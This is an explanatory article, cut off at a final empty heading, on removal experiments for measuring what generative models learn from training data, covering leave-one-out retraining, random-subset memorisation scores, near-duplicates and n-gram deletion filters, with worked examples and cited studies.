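# Removing Training Data to Find Out What a Generative Model Has Learned

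## What a removal experiment is

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large collection of examples. A removal experiment tests what a model learned from particular examples in that collection. The experimenter trains one model on the whole collection, obtains a second that was trained without part of it, and compares what the two produce. If the output changes, it depended on the missing part, and if it stays the same, the remaining data was enough to produce it.

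Removal experiments are older than generative models. Statisticians who fitted straight lines to measurements wanted to know whether one odd data point had pulled the line out of place, since a single outlier can move a line fitted by least squares arbitrarily far. The direct check was to delete the point and fit the line again. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this method to Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics in 1982.

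### How the models learn

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Training uses the same prediction task on existing documents, where the right answer is known because the next token is already on the page. The penalty for a bad prediction is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. For a document d with T tokens, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the average as

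L(d) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to estimate noise. The training procedure mixes random noise into a training image and adjusts the model to estimate that noise more accurately. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) describes how the trained model then generates an image. It starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, subtracts the estimate, rescales the result and adds a small amount of fresh noise, repeating these steps many times until an image is left. Many diffusion models also take a prompt, a written description that guides this process.

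Both kinds of model are neural networks, which are long formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT2-small, a language model that researchers still use because it is so small, has 124 million of them. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. For each example, or small batch of examples, the procedure calculates the gradient of the loss, a list that gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a small step the other way:

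new weight = old weight − ε × (that weight's entry in the gradient),

where ε sets the size of the step. Everything the model retains from its training data it retains through steps of this kind.

### Why the weights do not show which examples mattered

Even an expert who inspects a finished model's weights cannot say how the training data produced them. The philosopher Anders Søgaard named this problem "training-opacity". Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, attribute much of the difficulty to feedback. The gradient entry for a single weight depends on the current values of all the other weights, and earlier examples set those values. A document's effect on the model therefore depends on the random numbers the weights started from and on which documents came before it.

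A log of every training step would not show what the model would have been like without a given document either. It would record the document's immediate effect, but without the document every later step would also have been a little different, and the log has no entries for steps that never happened. Stein and Raidl cite an image classification experiment in which Koh and Liang altered one training image imperceptibly, and the retrained classifier changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have predicted that by inspecting the data. According to Dai and Gifford (2026) in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, ordinary training leaves every parameter "causally entangled with every training sample", and a full removal means training again from the start.

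### The experiment and its four choices

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let D be the full training set and s the unit of removal, the part taken out in one step. Let A be the training procedure and r the random choices it makes along the way. The full model is then A(D, r), and the counterfactual model, trained in the same way but without the unit, is A(D∖s, r). Let m be any measurement on a model that yields a number. The influence of s on that measurement is

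influence of s = m(A(D, r)) − m(A(D∖s, r)).

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence this way, except for r, which the classical definition leaves out. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the loss as the measurement and subtract in the opposite order. Because a lower loss is better, a positive number still means that the example helped. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking each paper's sign convention.

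To use the formula, an experimenter has to choose the unit to remove, how to remove it, what to keep the same between the two models, and how to measure the change.

The unit can be one document or one image, in which case the design is called leave-one-out. It can also be much larger, and the training set can be divided in any way. Dai and Gifford ran some tests with single images as units, others with all the photographs of one person, and others with all the works of one artist. The choice of unit matters because related examples often act together. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a coherent group is often larger than the sum of its members' separate influences.

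The reference method for removing a unit is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This works for any kind of model, and the unit is certain to be gone because the new model never saw it. The alternatives are to build the model from separately trained parts and switch off those that saw the unit, to estimate the effect of removal from the gradients of a single trained model, or to alter a finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the unit.

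Chance enters the experiment twice, so it matters what the two models have in common. It first enters in training, through the random starting weights and the random order of the data, which together make up the training seed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models with the same recipe and data, changing only the seed. Five ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three failed to converge and ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If one of those three had also been missing a document, an experimenter could have wrongly attributed its higher perplexity to the missing document. The usual precautions are to give both models the same seed, or to train many pairs and average the results, which gives an expected influence over seeds. Sharing a seed helps but is imperfect, because the two runs diverge from the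 point where the missing unit would have appeared.

The finished model's output also depends on chance. For a diffusion model, this sampling noise consists of the starting noise and the noise added at each step. Dai and Gifford point out that fixing both completely determines the image a model produces. An experimenter who saves the noise can therefore give it to the counterfactual model, with the same prompt, to see what image it would have produced without the unit. With fresh noise, the two models' images would differ even if removing the unit had no effect.

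The last choice is what to measure. For text, it may be the probability of a particular continuation, the loss, or the words generated. A crude measure can hide an effect. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, considered recording only whether an image classifier's answer was right. That would have discarded the model's confidence, so they instead recorded the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. For pictures, Dai and Gifford measured the distance between the pixels of the two images. Because pixel distances can mislead, they also measured the distance between the images as represented by networks trained to register content.

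Averaging over seeds is itself a choice of measure. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Which point was more influential depends on whether the average or the spread is of interest.

### A model that only counts

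A model simple enough to work out by hand illustrates all of this. Suppose four documents contain the words "the cat sat on the", and three continue with "mat" and one with "hat". The model learns by counting, so the probability it gives a word is the share of documents in which that word came next. It has no training seed because counting gives the same result every time.

| Documents removed | Probability of "mat" | Probability of "hat" | Most likely word |
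|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/4 | mat |
| The "hat" document | 1 | 0 | mat |
| One "mat" document | 2/3 | 1/3 | mat |
| All three "mat" documents | 0 | 1 | hat |

Removing the "hat" document lowers the probability of "hat" from 1/4 to 0, so the model's entire ability to produce that word came from one document. An experimenter who looked only at the most likely word would report no effect, because that word is "mat" both before and after the removal. But the loss on "hat" rises from about 1.39 to infinity, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value.

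Removing any one of the three "mat" documents lowers the probability of "mat" from 3/4 to 2/3, a drop of 1/12, and again does not change the most likely word. A leave-one-out test that looked only at the most likely word would therefore show no document to be necessary for the answer "mat", even though removing all three changes the answer to "hat". Adding up the changes in probability also underestimates the joint effect, because the three separate drops total 1/4, while removing the documents together produces a drop of 3/4. This happens because the documents are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information, and real training sets contain a great deal of redundancy.

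We can't answer "did this document matter?" until we specify the unit removed and the measure of the effect. Depending on those choices, a removal experiment can find no effect, a small effect or total dependence, so a report that leaves out either one is close to meaningless.

The counting model also illustrates sampling noise. To generate a word, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints "mat" if the number is below the probability of "mat", and "hat" otherwise. Suppose one "mat" document is removed, and the models with and without it use the same random number. The printed word changes only if the number lies between 2/3 and 3/4, so the effect of the removal is to change the word in one draw out of twelve. If each model uses its own random number instead, the two words differ in five cases out of twelve. Most of that is chance, because two separate draws from the full model already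 differ in three cases out of eight.

### Three questions for one experiment

People run removal experiments for different purposes, and the same result can mean different things depending on the purpose.

One purpose is to detect memorisation. In everyday speech, a model has memorised a text if it can recite it. Hammoudeh and Lowd take a narrower definition from the research literature, in which memorisation is an example's influence on itself, meaning how much better the model does on the example because that example was in the training data. Averaged over many training runs with and without the example, this influence is called counterfactual memorisation. In the counting model, the "hat" document is memorised in this sense and the "mat" documents hardly are. A model may recite a famous speech perfectly, but if the speech appears in thousands of documents, deleting one copy changes nothing,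 so no single copy is memorised by the narrower definition.

Data attribution starts from a model's output, which need not resemble any training example, and assigns it, or a share of it, to particular training examples. Yu and colleagues treat an attribution as a prediction that a model trained without those examples would no longer behave in this way, which can be tested, at least in principle. Trouble is likely when many examples contain the same fact. In their example, dozens of differently worded articles may say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and then removing any one of them would not make the model lose the fact.

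A third use of removal is to find out what a model can learn without a certain kind of evidence. The experimenter removes a large unit, such as all text on one subject, and tests what the model can still do. In data attribution, an unchanged output means that the output did not depend on the unit. Here, it may mean that the model inferred the missing information from the remaining data, or that the removal missed a few relevant documents. The counting model cannot make such inferences, so the probability of "mat" is zero once the three "mat" documents are gone. A neural network can combine scattered evidence, and the experiment tries to measure how far it can do so.

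### The cost of one retraining per example

The obvious design is to leave out each example in turn and retrain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls this "the most naive method", and the objection is that it takes too much compute. A training set of n examples needs n + 1 training runs, one for the full model and one with each example left out. These runs must also be repeated, because results vary with the random seed. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of runs needed to estimate one example's influence to within a standard deviation of σ grows with 1/σ², so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For the whole training set, the number grows with n/σ².

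Retraining a model once for each removed training image is feasible at a small scale. Dai and Gifford did this with diffusion models on two sets of small pictures of handwritten digits, one of 256 images and one of 1,024, training 1,282 models in total. Ilyas and colleagues reduced the training time of a small image classifier to 17 seconds, so one machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 models a day. They trained about four million networks in all, though on random subsets of their images rather than removing one image at a time.

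Retraining a large model once for each document removed is not feasible. If training took a single day and the collection held a million documents, both modest figures, one leave-one-out pass would occupy the same machines for more than 2,700 years, and repeating it over several random seeds would multiply that time. Real language models train on billions to trillions of tokens, and few organisations can afford to train a leading one even once.

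The methods that need less compute reduce it in different ways. Training on random subsets makes each run informative about every example, since each example is present in some runs and absent from others, but *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) still puts the typical requirement at tens of thousands of retrainings. Switching off parts of a model, estimating from gradients and erasing from a finished model can avoid a new training run for each removal, but retraining is still the natural check on whether these methods work. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes leave-one-out retraining as a straightforward source of the true values for comparison, though Yu and colleagues complain that hardly anyone has the resources to compute them for large models.

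## Measuring memorisation by training on random subsets

With random subsets in place of leave-one-out, a few hundred models can supply a counterfactual memorisation score for each of millions of documents.

### The procedure

The experimenter picks a fraction r, such as a quarter, draws a random subset S containing that fraction of the training set D, and trains a model on S from scratch. The experimenter repeats this with new random subsets until there are m models, and records which examples each model was trained on.

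To score an example x, the experimenter sorts the models into two groups. The IN models had x in their subset and the OUT models did not. All of them make predictions on x, and the score is the average performance of the IN models minus that of the OUT models:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) given x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) given x not in S].

As before, A is the training procedure. M is any measure of how well a model does on x, and E is the average over random subsets and training seeds.

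Besides x, an IN model and an OUT model differ in which other documents they were trained on and in their starting weights, so comparing just one of each would reveal very little about x. But because x was assigned to models at random, as a drug is assigned to patients in a medical trial, these other differences average out as both groups grow.

The same models serve every example because only the sorting changes. Suppose x is a rare text and y is a common phrase, and four models have these invented accuracies:

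| Model | Saw x | Saw y | Accuracy on x | Accuracy on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.34 | 0.89 |

For x, the IN models are 1 and 2, with an average of 0.90, and the OUT models are 3 and 4, with an average of 0.35, so the score is 0.55. For y, the IN models are 1 and 3, with an average of 0.90, and the OUT models are 2 and 4, with an average of 0.88, so the score is 0.02. The IN averages are the same for both texts, so we need the OUT models to see that predicting x well depended on having it in the training set.

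### Image classifiers and image generators

The definition comes from work on classifiers, models that assign a label to each input. Vitaly Feldman proposed it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) and offered a reason why memorising labels might be useful. Real datasets have a "long tail" of rare and atypical examples whose labels can't be predicted well from the rest of the data. Some of these examples help with similar cases later, and others are mislabelled. Because the two can be statistically indistinguishable, a training procedure has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy.

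Testing this by leave-one-out would have taken millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020) introduced the subset design in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* to reduce that number. They trained 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They trained each classifier on a random 70% of the images in its dataset. About 32% of the ImageNet images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more.

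They then checked their estimates by removing data. In CIFAR-100 they had found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image appeared to raise accuracy on a particular test image. When they deleted the training images in those pairs and retrained, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop over the whole test set, so the estimates had correctly identified the test images that would be affected.

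As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but the number of images with scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. They concluded that memorisation happens mostly in the deeper layers. The shortcut fails as a removal experiment because those layers had already been trained on every image, so leaving an image out of a subset did not remove its influence from the model.

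van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, carried the idea over to image generation. They used variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images into short codes and to turn codes back into images. A generator has no label to get right, so they measured the probability it assigns to the image itself:

score(x) = log P(x | D) − log P(x | D without x).

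A score of 10 means that the image is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable when it was in the training data. To estimate the scores, they divided the data at random into ten parts, trained ten models, each on all but one part, and repeated this process ten times. Each image was therefore missing from the training data of 10 of the 100 models.

One handwritten digit had a log-probability of about −178 when it was left out of the training data, which made it look like a far outlier. When it was included, its log-probability was about −97, which is about average for images of that digit. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, more than half of the most strongly memorised images also had unremarkable probabilities under models trained on them. Looking for images with low probability under the finished model would have missed these.

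The scores also correlated little with the usual check for copying, which generates some images and looks for their nearest neighbours in the training set. That check depends on which images the model happens to generate, and if it compares raw pixels, it can miss a copy that has shifted by a few pixels.

### Four hundred language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the design to text. They used three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English Wikipedia articles in Wiki40B. For each collection, they took the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) and trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of those documents. Each document therefore had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. The models were small, with 112 million parameters, and were trained for 60 passes over their data.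 The measure M was per-token accuracy, the share of a document's tokens that matched the model's top prediction.

The highest-scoring text mostly did not look like ordinary English prose. In RealNews, an announcement from 1937 printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while a soup recipe and a page partly in Arabic each scored 0.58. News reports of specific events tended to score in the middle. One about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.28. Pages made from templates scored lowest, such as notices of newly available stock options in which little changes except the company and the figures. Two of those scored about 0.036.

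A text can score low because it is so predictable that the OUT models do well on it, or because it is so difficult that the IN models do badly too. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues plotted each score against the sum of the IN and OUT accuracies. Memorisation peaked at intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because the models had not learned them even after 60 passes.

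The same 400 models can also show how a training document x affects a different text x′. The sorting still goes by x, but the models now make predictions on x′:

influence of x on x′ = E[M(A(S), x′) given x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) given x not in S].

Memorisation is the special case of influence where x′ is x itself. Zhang and colleagues first measured influence on texts from a validation set, which none of the models had trained on. The largest influences came from near-copies. One Reuters report about archaeologists was in both the training and validation sets, under web addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". The training copy's influence on the validation copy was 0.378, equal to its memorisation score. The influence was 0.12 for an article about Pope Benedict XVI that appeared on two websites, and 0.07 for two slightly different reports of the same ice hockey match. Below 0.02,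 the researchers could see no relation between the paired texts.

Training documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 had noticeably less influence on validation documents than those scoring just below, perhaps because much of the highly memorised text is odd in ways that no validation document shares.

They also looked at 24,576 articles written by Grover, a larger news-writing model trained on RealNews. A real bulletin of Azerbaijani exchange rates from 15 March had an influence of 0.18 on a similar bulletin that Grover wrote and dated 15 April. The experiment measured this influence by removing the March bulletin from the small models' training data and testing how well those models predicted Grover's text. Nobody retrained Grover without the bulletin, so whether it would still have written the article is unknown.

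### The error from a limited number of models

An average over 100 IN models and 300 OUT models still contains some chance. Feldman and Zhang proved a limit on the error for scores that count answers as right or wrong. With t models, and p the smaller of the fraction of data put in and the fraction left out,

mean squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2.

The bound does not depend on the size of the training set, so the number of models needed does not grow with the dataset as it does for leave-one-out. With 4,000 models trained on 70% subsets, the typical error is at most 0.035. With 400 models trained on 25% subsets, the limit is 0.12, which is larger than most of the scores in the language experiment. But the bound is a worst case, and accuracy averaged over hundreds of tokens varies much less between runs than a single right-or-wrong answer does.

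To measure stability, Zhang and colleagues ranked the documents by score using two separate groups of models and compared the rankings. Agreement was poor with only a few models per group, but was nearly perfect and beginning to level off at 96. They also report a rank correlation of at least 0.992 between the rankings from 192 models and from all 400, though some of that agreement is automatic because the 400 include the 192.

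At the other extreme, *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models, one trained on a random half of the data and one trained without that half, gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of including a document half the time. Unbiased means that the estimate is right on average over many such pairs. The estimate from any one pair also depends on chance differences in the split and the two training runs, so it is of little use for singling out a particular document.

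Influence scores need more care than memorisation scores because there are so many more of them. Two million training documents give two million estimates for each validation text, and the largest estimate will often be large by chance. Feldman and Zhang set their threshold for influence at 0.15 partly for this reason. When they ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

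The other difficulty is that every model trains on less data than the full model, and training more models does not fix this. The choice of r is a compromise, because a larger subset is closer to the full training set but leaves fewer OUT models. Each language model trained on about half a million documents instead of two million, so it had less other text from which to learn whatever x contains. The models also began to overfit after about 5 of their 60 passes, and memorisation kept growing with further passes, whereas large language models often train on their data only once. The ranking of documents by memorisation may well carry over to such models, but there is no good reason to expect the memorisation scores to.

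### Near-duplicates

The OUT models for a document may still have been trained on near-duplicates of it, in which case the document's memorisation score is low. The famous speech that appears in thousands of documents is an example. The score is meant to be low in such cases, because it is designed to filter out text that many documents share.

How low the score falls depends on r. Take the rare text from before, which models predict with accuracy 0.90 if they trained on it and 0.35 if they did not. Suppose the training set also contains k near-duplicates of it, and that training on any one of them is enough to reach 0.90. An OUT model then has accuracy 0.35 only if its subset contains none of the near-duplicates, which happens with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, so the score is 0.55 × (1 − r)ᵏ.

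| Near-duplicates | Score with 25% subsets | Score with 70% subsets | Score with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0 |

A single near-duplicate brings a text's leave-one-out score to zero, but with 25% subsets the text still looks strongly memorised, because three quarters of the OUT models also lack the near-duplicate. Two experiments with different subset sizes can therefore give different results for the same document even if both were done correctly.

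The measured scores follow this pattern, though less neatly. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 documents in RealNews with at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score was −0.39. Checks for recited text show the opposite, because models recite repeated text more often. Even a deduplicated version of C4 gave much the same distribution of scores. It still contained many copies of a placeholder page for former pupils of American schools, which were identical except for the names and scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

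Influence scores can reveal learning from near-duplicates, which the memorisation score can miss. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes an experiment that added near-duplicates of some training records and left others unique. The records with near-duplicates had memorisation scores three times lower on average, because some of the influence had spread over the similar records. A unique record's largest influence is its own, and it is much larger than any other, so the ratio of the largest influence to the second largest separated the two kinds of record better than the memorisation score did. A low memorisation score with several influences of similar size suggests that the model learned the text from many copies, and the next step is to remove those copies together.

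### An average over models nobody released

The score is an average over hundreds of models trained for the experiment, so it describes how much a training procedure tends to memorise a document. A company's released model is the product of a single training run, usually on far more data. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) therefore call the subset score "architectural" memorisation. Their method estimates memorisation in one particular model without training any others, if its developers saved copies during training.

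The method comes from econometrics, where it goes by the name difference-in-differences. A model that passes through its data once sees each batch of documents at a known step. Its predictions on that batch improve afterwards, but some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the model was getting better at English in general. Held-out documents, which the model never trains on, show how much. The estimate for a batch is

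(improvement on the batch since just before training on it) − (improvement on held-out text over the same steps).

Suppose the average log-probability of the batch rises by 60 and that of the held-out text rises by 45. The estimated memorisation is then 15. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had trained on neither, and nobody can fully check that assumption.

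Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. A batch had the strongest effect immediately after the model was trained on it. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches had no detectable effect, and the last ones had the largest. Averaging over subsets and seeds hides these patterns because it mixes runs in which the document came early with runs in which it came late.

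However, the estimate applies only to groups of documents. Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 text sequences for every thousand training steps, and an average over 100 sequences can be close to zero even if the model has memorised one of them thoroughly. The subset design is still the best of these methods for measuring memorisation of individual documents.

### Inserting text instead of removing it

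Training hundreds of models is impractical at larger sizes, but a single pair can still reveal a good deal about memorisation if the experimenter controls what differs between them. *HUBBLE*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, trained such pairs with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The standard model in each pair was trained on an ordinary web corpus. The perturbed model was trained on the same corpus with added book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, after the researchers had searched for and deleted existing documents that matched them.

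Wei and colleagues inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. The texts inserted zero times therefore serve as a comparison group within the perturbed model, and thousands of texts share one training run. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, little enough to leave the model's general abilities intact. To check that the different kinds of text were not affecting one another, they trained three more models, each with only one kind of inserted text, and the results matched.

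With the number of copies held fixed, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts less than those trained on 100 billion, so adding unrelated data dilutes memorisation. A password that appears once in a small corpus is therefore at more risk than the same password in a large one. This dilution is the best available reason to suspect that scores from quarter-sized training sets are too high for a model trained on the full set. Timing also mattered, as in the Pythia results. Texts inserted only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorised by the end, and texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole run.

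In the perturbed models, more copies meant more memorisation, whereas in RealNews more near-duplicates meant lower scores. These results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured what one copy adds when the others may still be present, while the perturbed models show what all the copies add together, compared with none. For someone whose address appears on fifty websites, the combined effect is probably the relevant one, and the memorisation score of any single page would be falsely reassuring.

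The approach can measure memorisation only for texts the experimenter inserted, not for the millions of documents already in the corpus.

### A substitute that needs no retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, try to separate rare from common text using only the finished model. They split a training text into an opening p and a continuation s. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it memorised that sentence, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder that it would produce after many openings. Their metric counts the text as memorised only if

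P(s | p) > a first threshold, and P(s | p) / P(s) > a second threshold.

Here P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation after its own opening. P(s) is its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data (5,000 in the main experiments). The ratio serves the same purpose as comparing IN and OUT models, but the opening changes instead of the model.

To see whether the two comparisons agree, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 passages from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and retrained a 124-million-parameter model without each passage in turn. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. This is partly because training on a passage can also make its continuation more probable after other openings, which raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues recommend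 the ratio for ranking texts and do not claim that its values can replace the counterfactual ones.

On the larger models OPT and Llama, between 55% and 90% of the sequences classed as memorised under earlier tests failed the new one. Leon Jaworski's name appears in many accounts of Watergate, and the phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of only 3, compared with 3,358 for a line about "misguided members of the Autonomie Club". Even in a set of sequences that each occurred once in the training data, around 40% were common by this standard.

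Those percentages depend on the second threshold, which Tiwari and colleagues set separately for each model using continuations they considered easy to predict. Whatever the threshold, some text can pass both tests without being memorised. For example, the right answer to a long sum is likely after that sum and unlikely after any other opening, so the text passes even if the model worked out the answer. In that case, an OUT model, which never saw the sum, would also get it right, so the text's memorisation score would be close to zero.

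## Deleting memorised examples and training again

Computing a memorisation score takes hundreds of models, but a simpler procedure needs only two. The experimenter trains a full model, finds texts that it can recite, deletes those texts from the training data, and trains a counterfactual model from scratch on the rest. If the full model could recite a text only because it had trained on copies of it, the counterfactual model should be unable to recite it.

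Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted memorised texts from the training data of language models and trained again. When they deleted only exact copies, the retrained models still reproduced at least 40% of the deleted texts word for word.

### Finding the texts and deleting them

Liu and colleagues trained four full models, with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted the model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model always chose its most probable next token. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 texts. Most researchers use a longer test, with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation, according to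 *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024).

To delete these texts, the researchers needed a rule for when the training data contains a text. The usual rules rely on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues count a text x as a member of the training set D if

at least one n-gram of x also occurs in some document in D.

With n = 50, a 50-token text is a member only if all of it appears unchanged in the training data. With n = 5, it is a member if any one of its 46 runs of five tokens appears there. Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens.

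They moved a 50-token window along the training data and deleted the window wherever it shared an n-gram with any of the recited texts. They did this for four values of n and trained a new model on each filtered dataset. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| Filter | Training tokens kept | Deleted texts still completed |
|---|---|---|
| n = 50 (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
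| n = 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| n = 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| n = 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

Size made little difference among the three larger models, and the smallest completed 48% of its texts after the exact filter. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 43% of its 100-token texts and 40% of its shorter ones. Counting near misses, where the output was within five token edits of the original, raised the figure for the shorter texts to 54%.

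The fall to 1.1% in the last row of the table is harder to interpret than the fall to 8.0%. The n = 5 filter deleted almost a third of the training data, much of which probably had little to do with the recited texts, so the resulting counterfactual model differs from the full model in far more than the missing texts.

### Chance between training runs

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on the data with exact copies deleted. Each of the five models completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the deleted texts, but they completed different ones. Only 22.5% of the deleted texts were completed by all five. The second model failed on about 18% of the texts that the first completed, although both had trained on the same data. A single counterfactual model's failure to complete a particular text is therefore weak evidence that completing it depended on the deleted copies.

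The same variation must affect the full model. Liu and colleagues chose the 151,598 texts because one particular model completed them. A second full model, trained on the same unfiltered data with a new seed, would probably fail to complete some of them. They did not train a second full model, so some of the completions may have disappeared by chance.

A replication gives some support to this worry. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took a copy of the open language model OLMo-2-1B saved partway through training and chose 1,000 texts that it could complete. The original model completed more of these texts at that point in training than at any other, which is what selection by chance would produce.

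Bordt and Pawelczyk then replaced every training sequence that contained one of the 1,000 texts and trained the model again on 210 billion tokens. They ran nine other experiments in the same training run, so they checked that none of these had put a deleted text back. The retrained model completed 74.4% of the texts, according to the main part of their paper, though the appendix gives the figure only as above 60%. Many of the recited texts they found were software licences and other boilerplate. The web contains many slightly different versions of such text, which probably explains much of why their figure is higher than 40%.

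### How a near-duplicate passes the filter

A small example shows how a text can survive its own deletion. For simplicity, count words instead of tokens, and suppose the full model recites this 20-word sentence:

"The old ferry leaves the north pier at noon and returns before dark unless the harbour master closes the channel."

The training data also contains a copy in which every tenth word is different, with "then" in place of "and" and "port" in place of "channel". The longest run the two sentences share is nine words. A third sentence, "On Sundays the harbour master closes the office early", is about something else but shares a run of five words with the first.

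| Sentence in the training data | Longest shared run | Filter with n = 20 | Filter with n = 10 | Filter with n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 20 words | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Copy with every tenth word changed | 9 words | kept | kept | deleted |
| Sentence about the office | 5 words | kept | kept | deleted |

The filters with n = 20 and n = 10 keep a sentence that contains 18 of the 20 words in order. The n = 5 filter removes that sentence, but also removes one that reveals nothing about the ferry. No value of n is right for every text, because the length of a shared run of words is a poor measure of how much one text reveals about another.

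A model trained only on this altered copy would probably end the sentence with "port" and fail an exact-match test. But if there are three altered copies, each with different words changed, every word of the original appears in its place in at least two of them. A model that learns the most common word at each position will then produce the original sentence, even though that sentence is nowhere in its training data.

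### What the surviving texts had in common

To see whether this explained the real cases, Liu and colleagues picked six surviving texts at random, two each from the filters with n = 50, 20 and 10. They searched the training data for passages within fewer than 20 token edits of these texts and found near-duplicates of all six. One text was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution. The filter had removed its exact copies, but one remaining passage had an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public", and another left out a comma and wrote "state" without a capital. The search took a lot of computation, so it covered only six of the tens of thousands of surviving texts.

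The surviving examples that Liu and colleagues printed also include many templates. One genealogy site has the question "Where did the Irish McSweeney family come from?" on one page and the same question with other surnames on other pages. A model can learn the wording from those other pages and copy the surname from the prompt. Templates are probably over-represented in this experiment because it tested only the openings of documents, where web pages tend to put their standard text. The 40% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the survival rate for ordinary prose.

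Most of the surviving texts printed in the paper after the n = 5 filter were predictable sequences, such as the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet or the days of December. A model can continue these without having memorised any particular page. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving the surviving texts to two models trained on other data. Both models completed a larger share of the texts that survived stronger filters. This suggests that the remaining texts were easier to predict, but the two models may have trained on copies of them.

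Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalisation, meaning a completion that neither neighbouring texts nor a recognisable pattern could explain. Still, one of the printed examples that the model could complete after the deletion is a little surprising. Given a numbered list that began with George Washington and broke off in the middle of John Adams's dates, the counterfactual model continued with Jefferson and Madison and the right years for both. It could not have worked out those facts by counting, so it presumably learned them from sentences that shared no run of five tokens with the list, which no overlap filter would connect with the deleted text.

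### Assembling a text from altered copies

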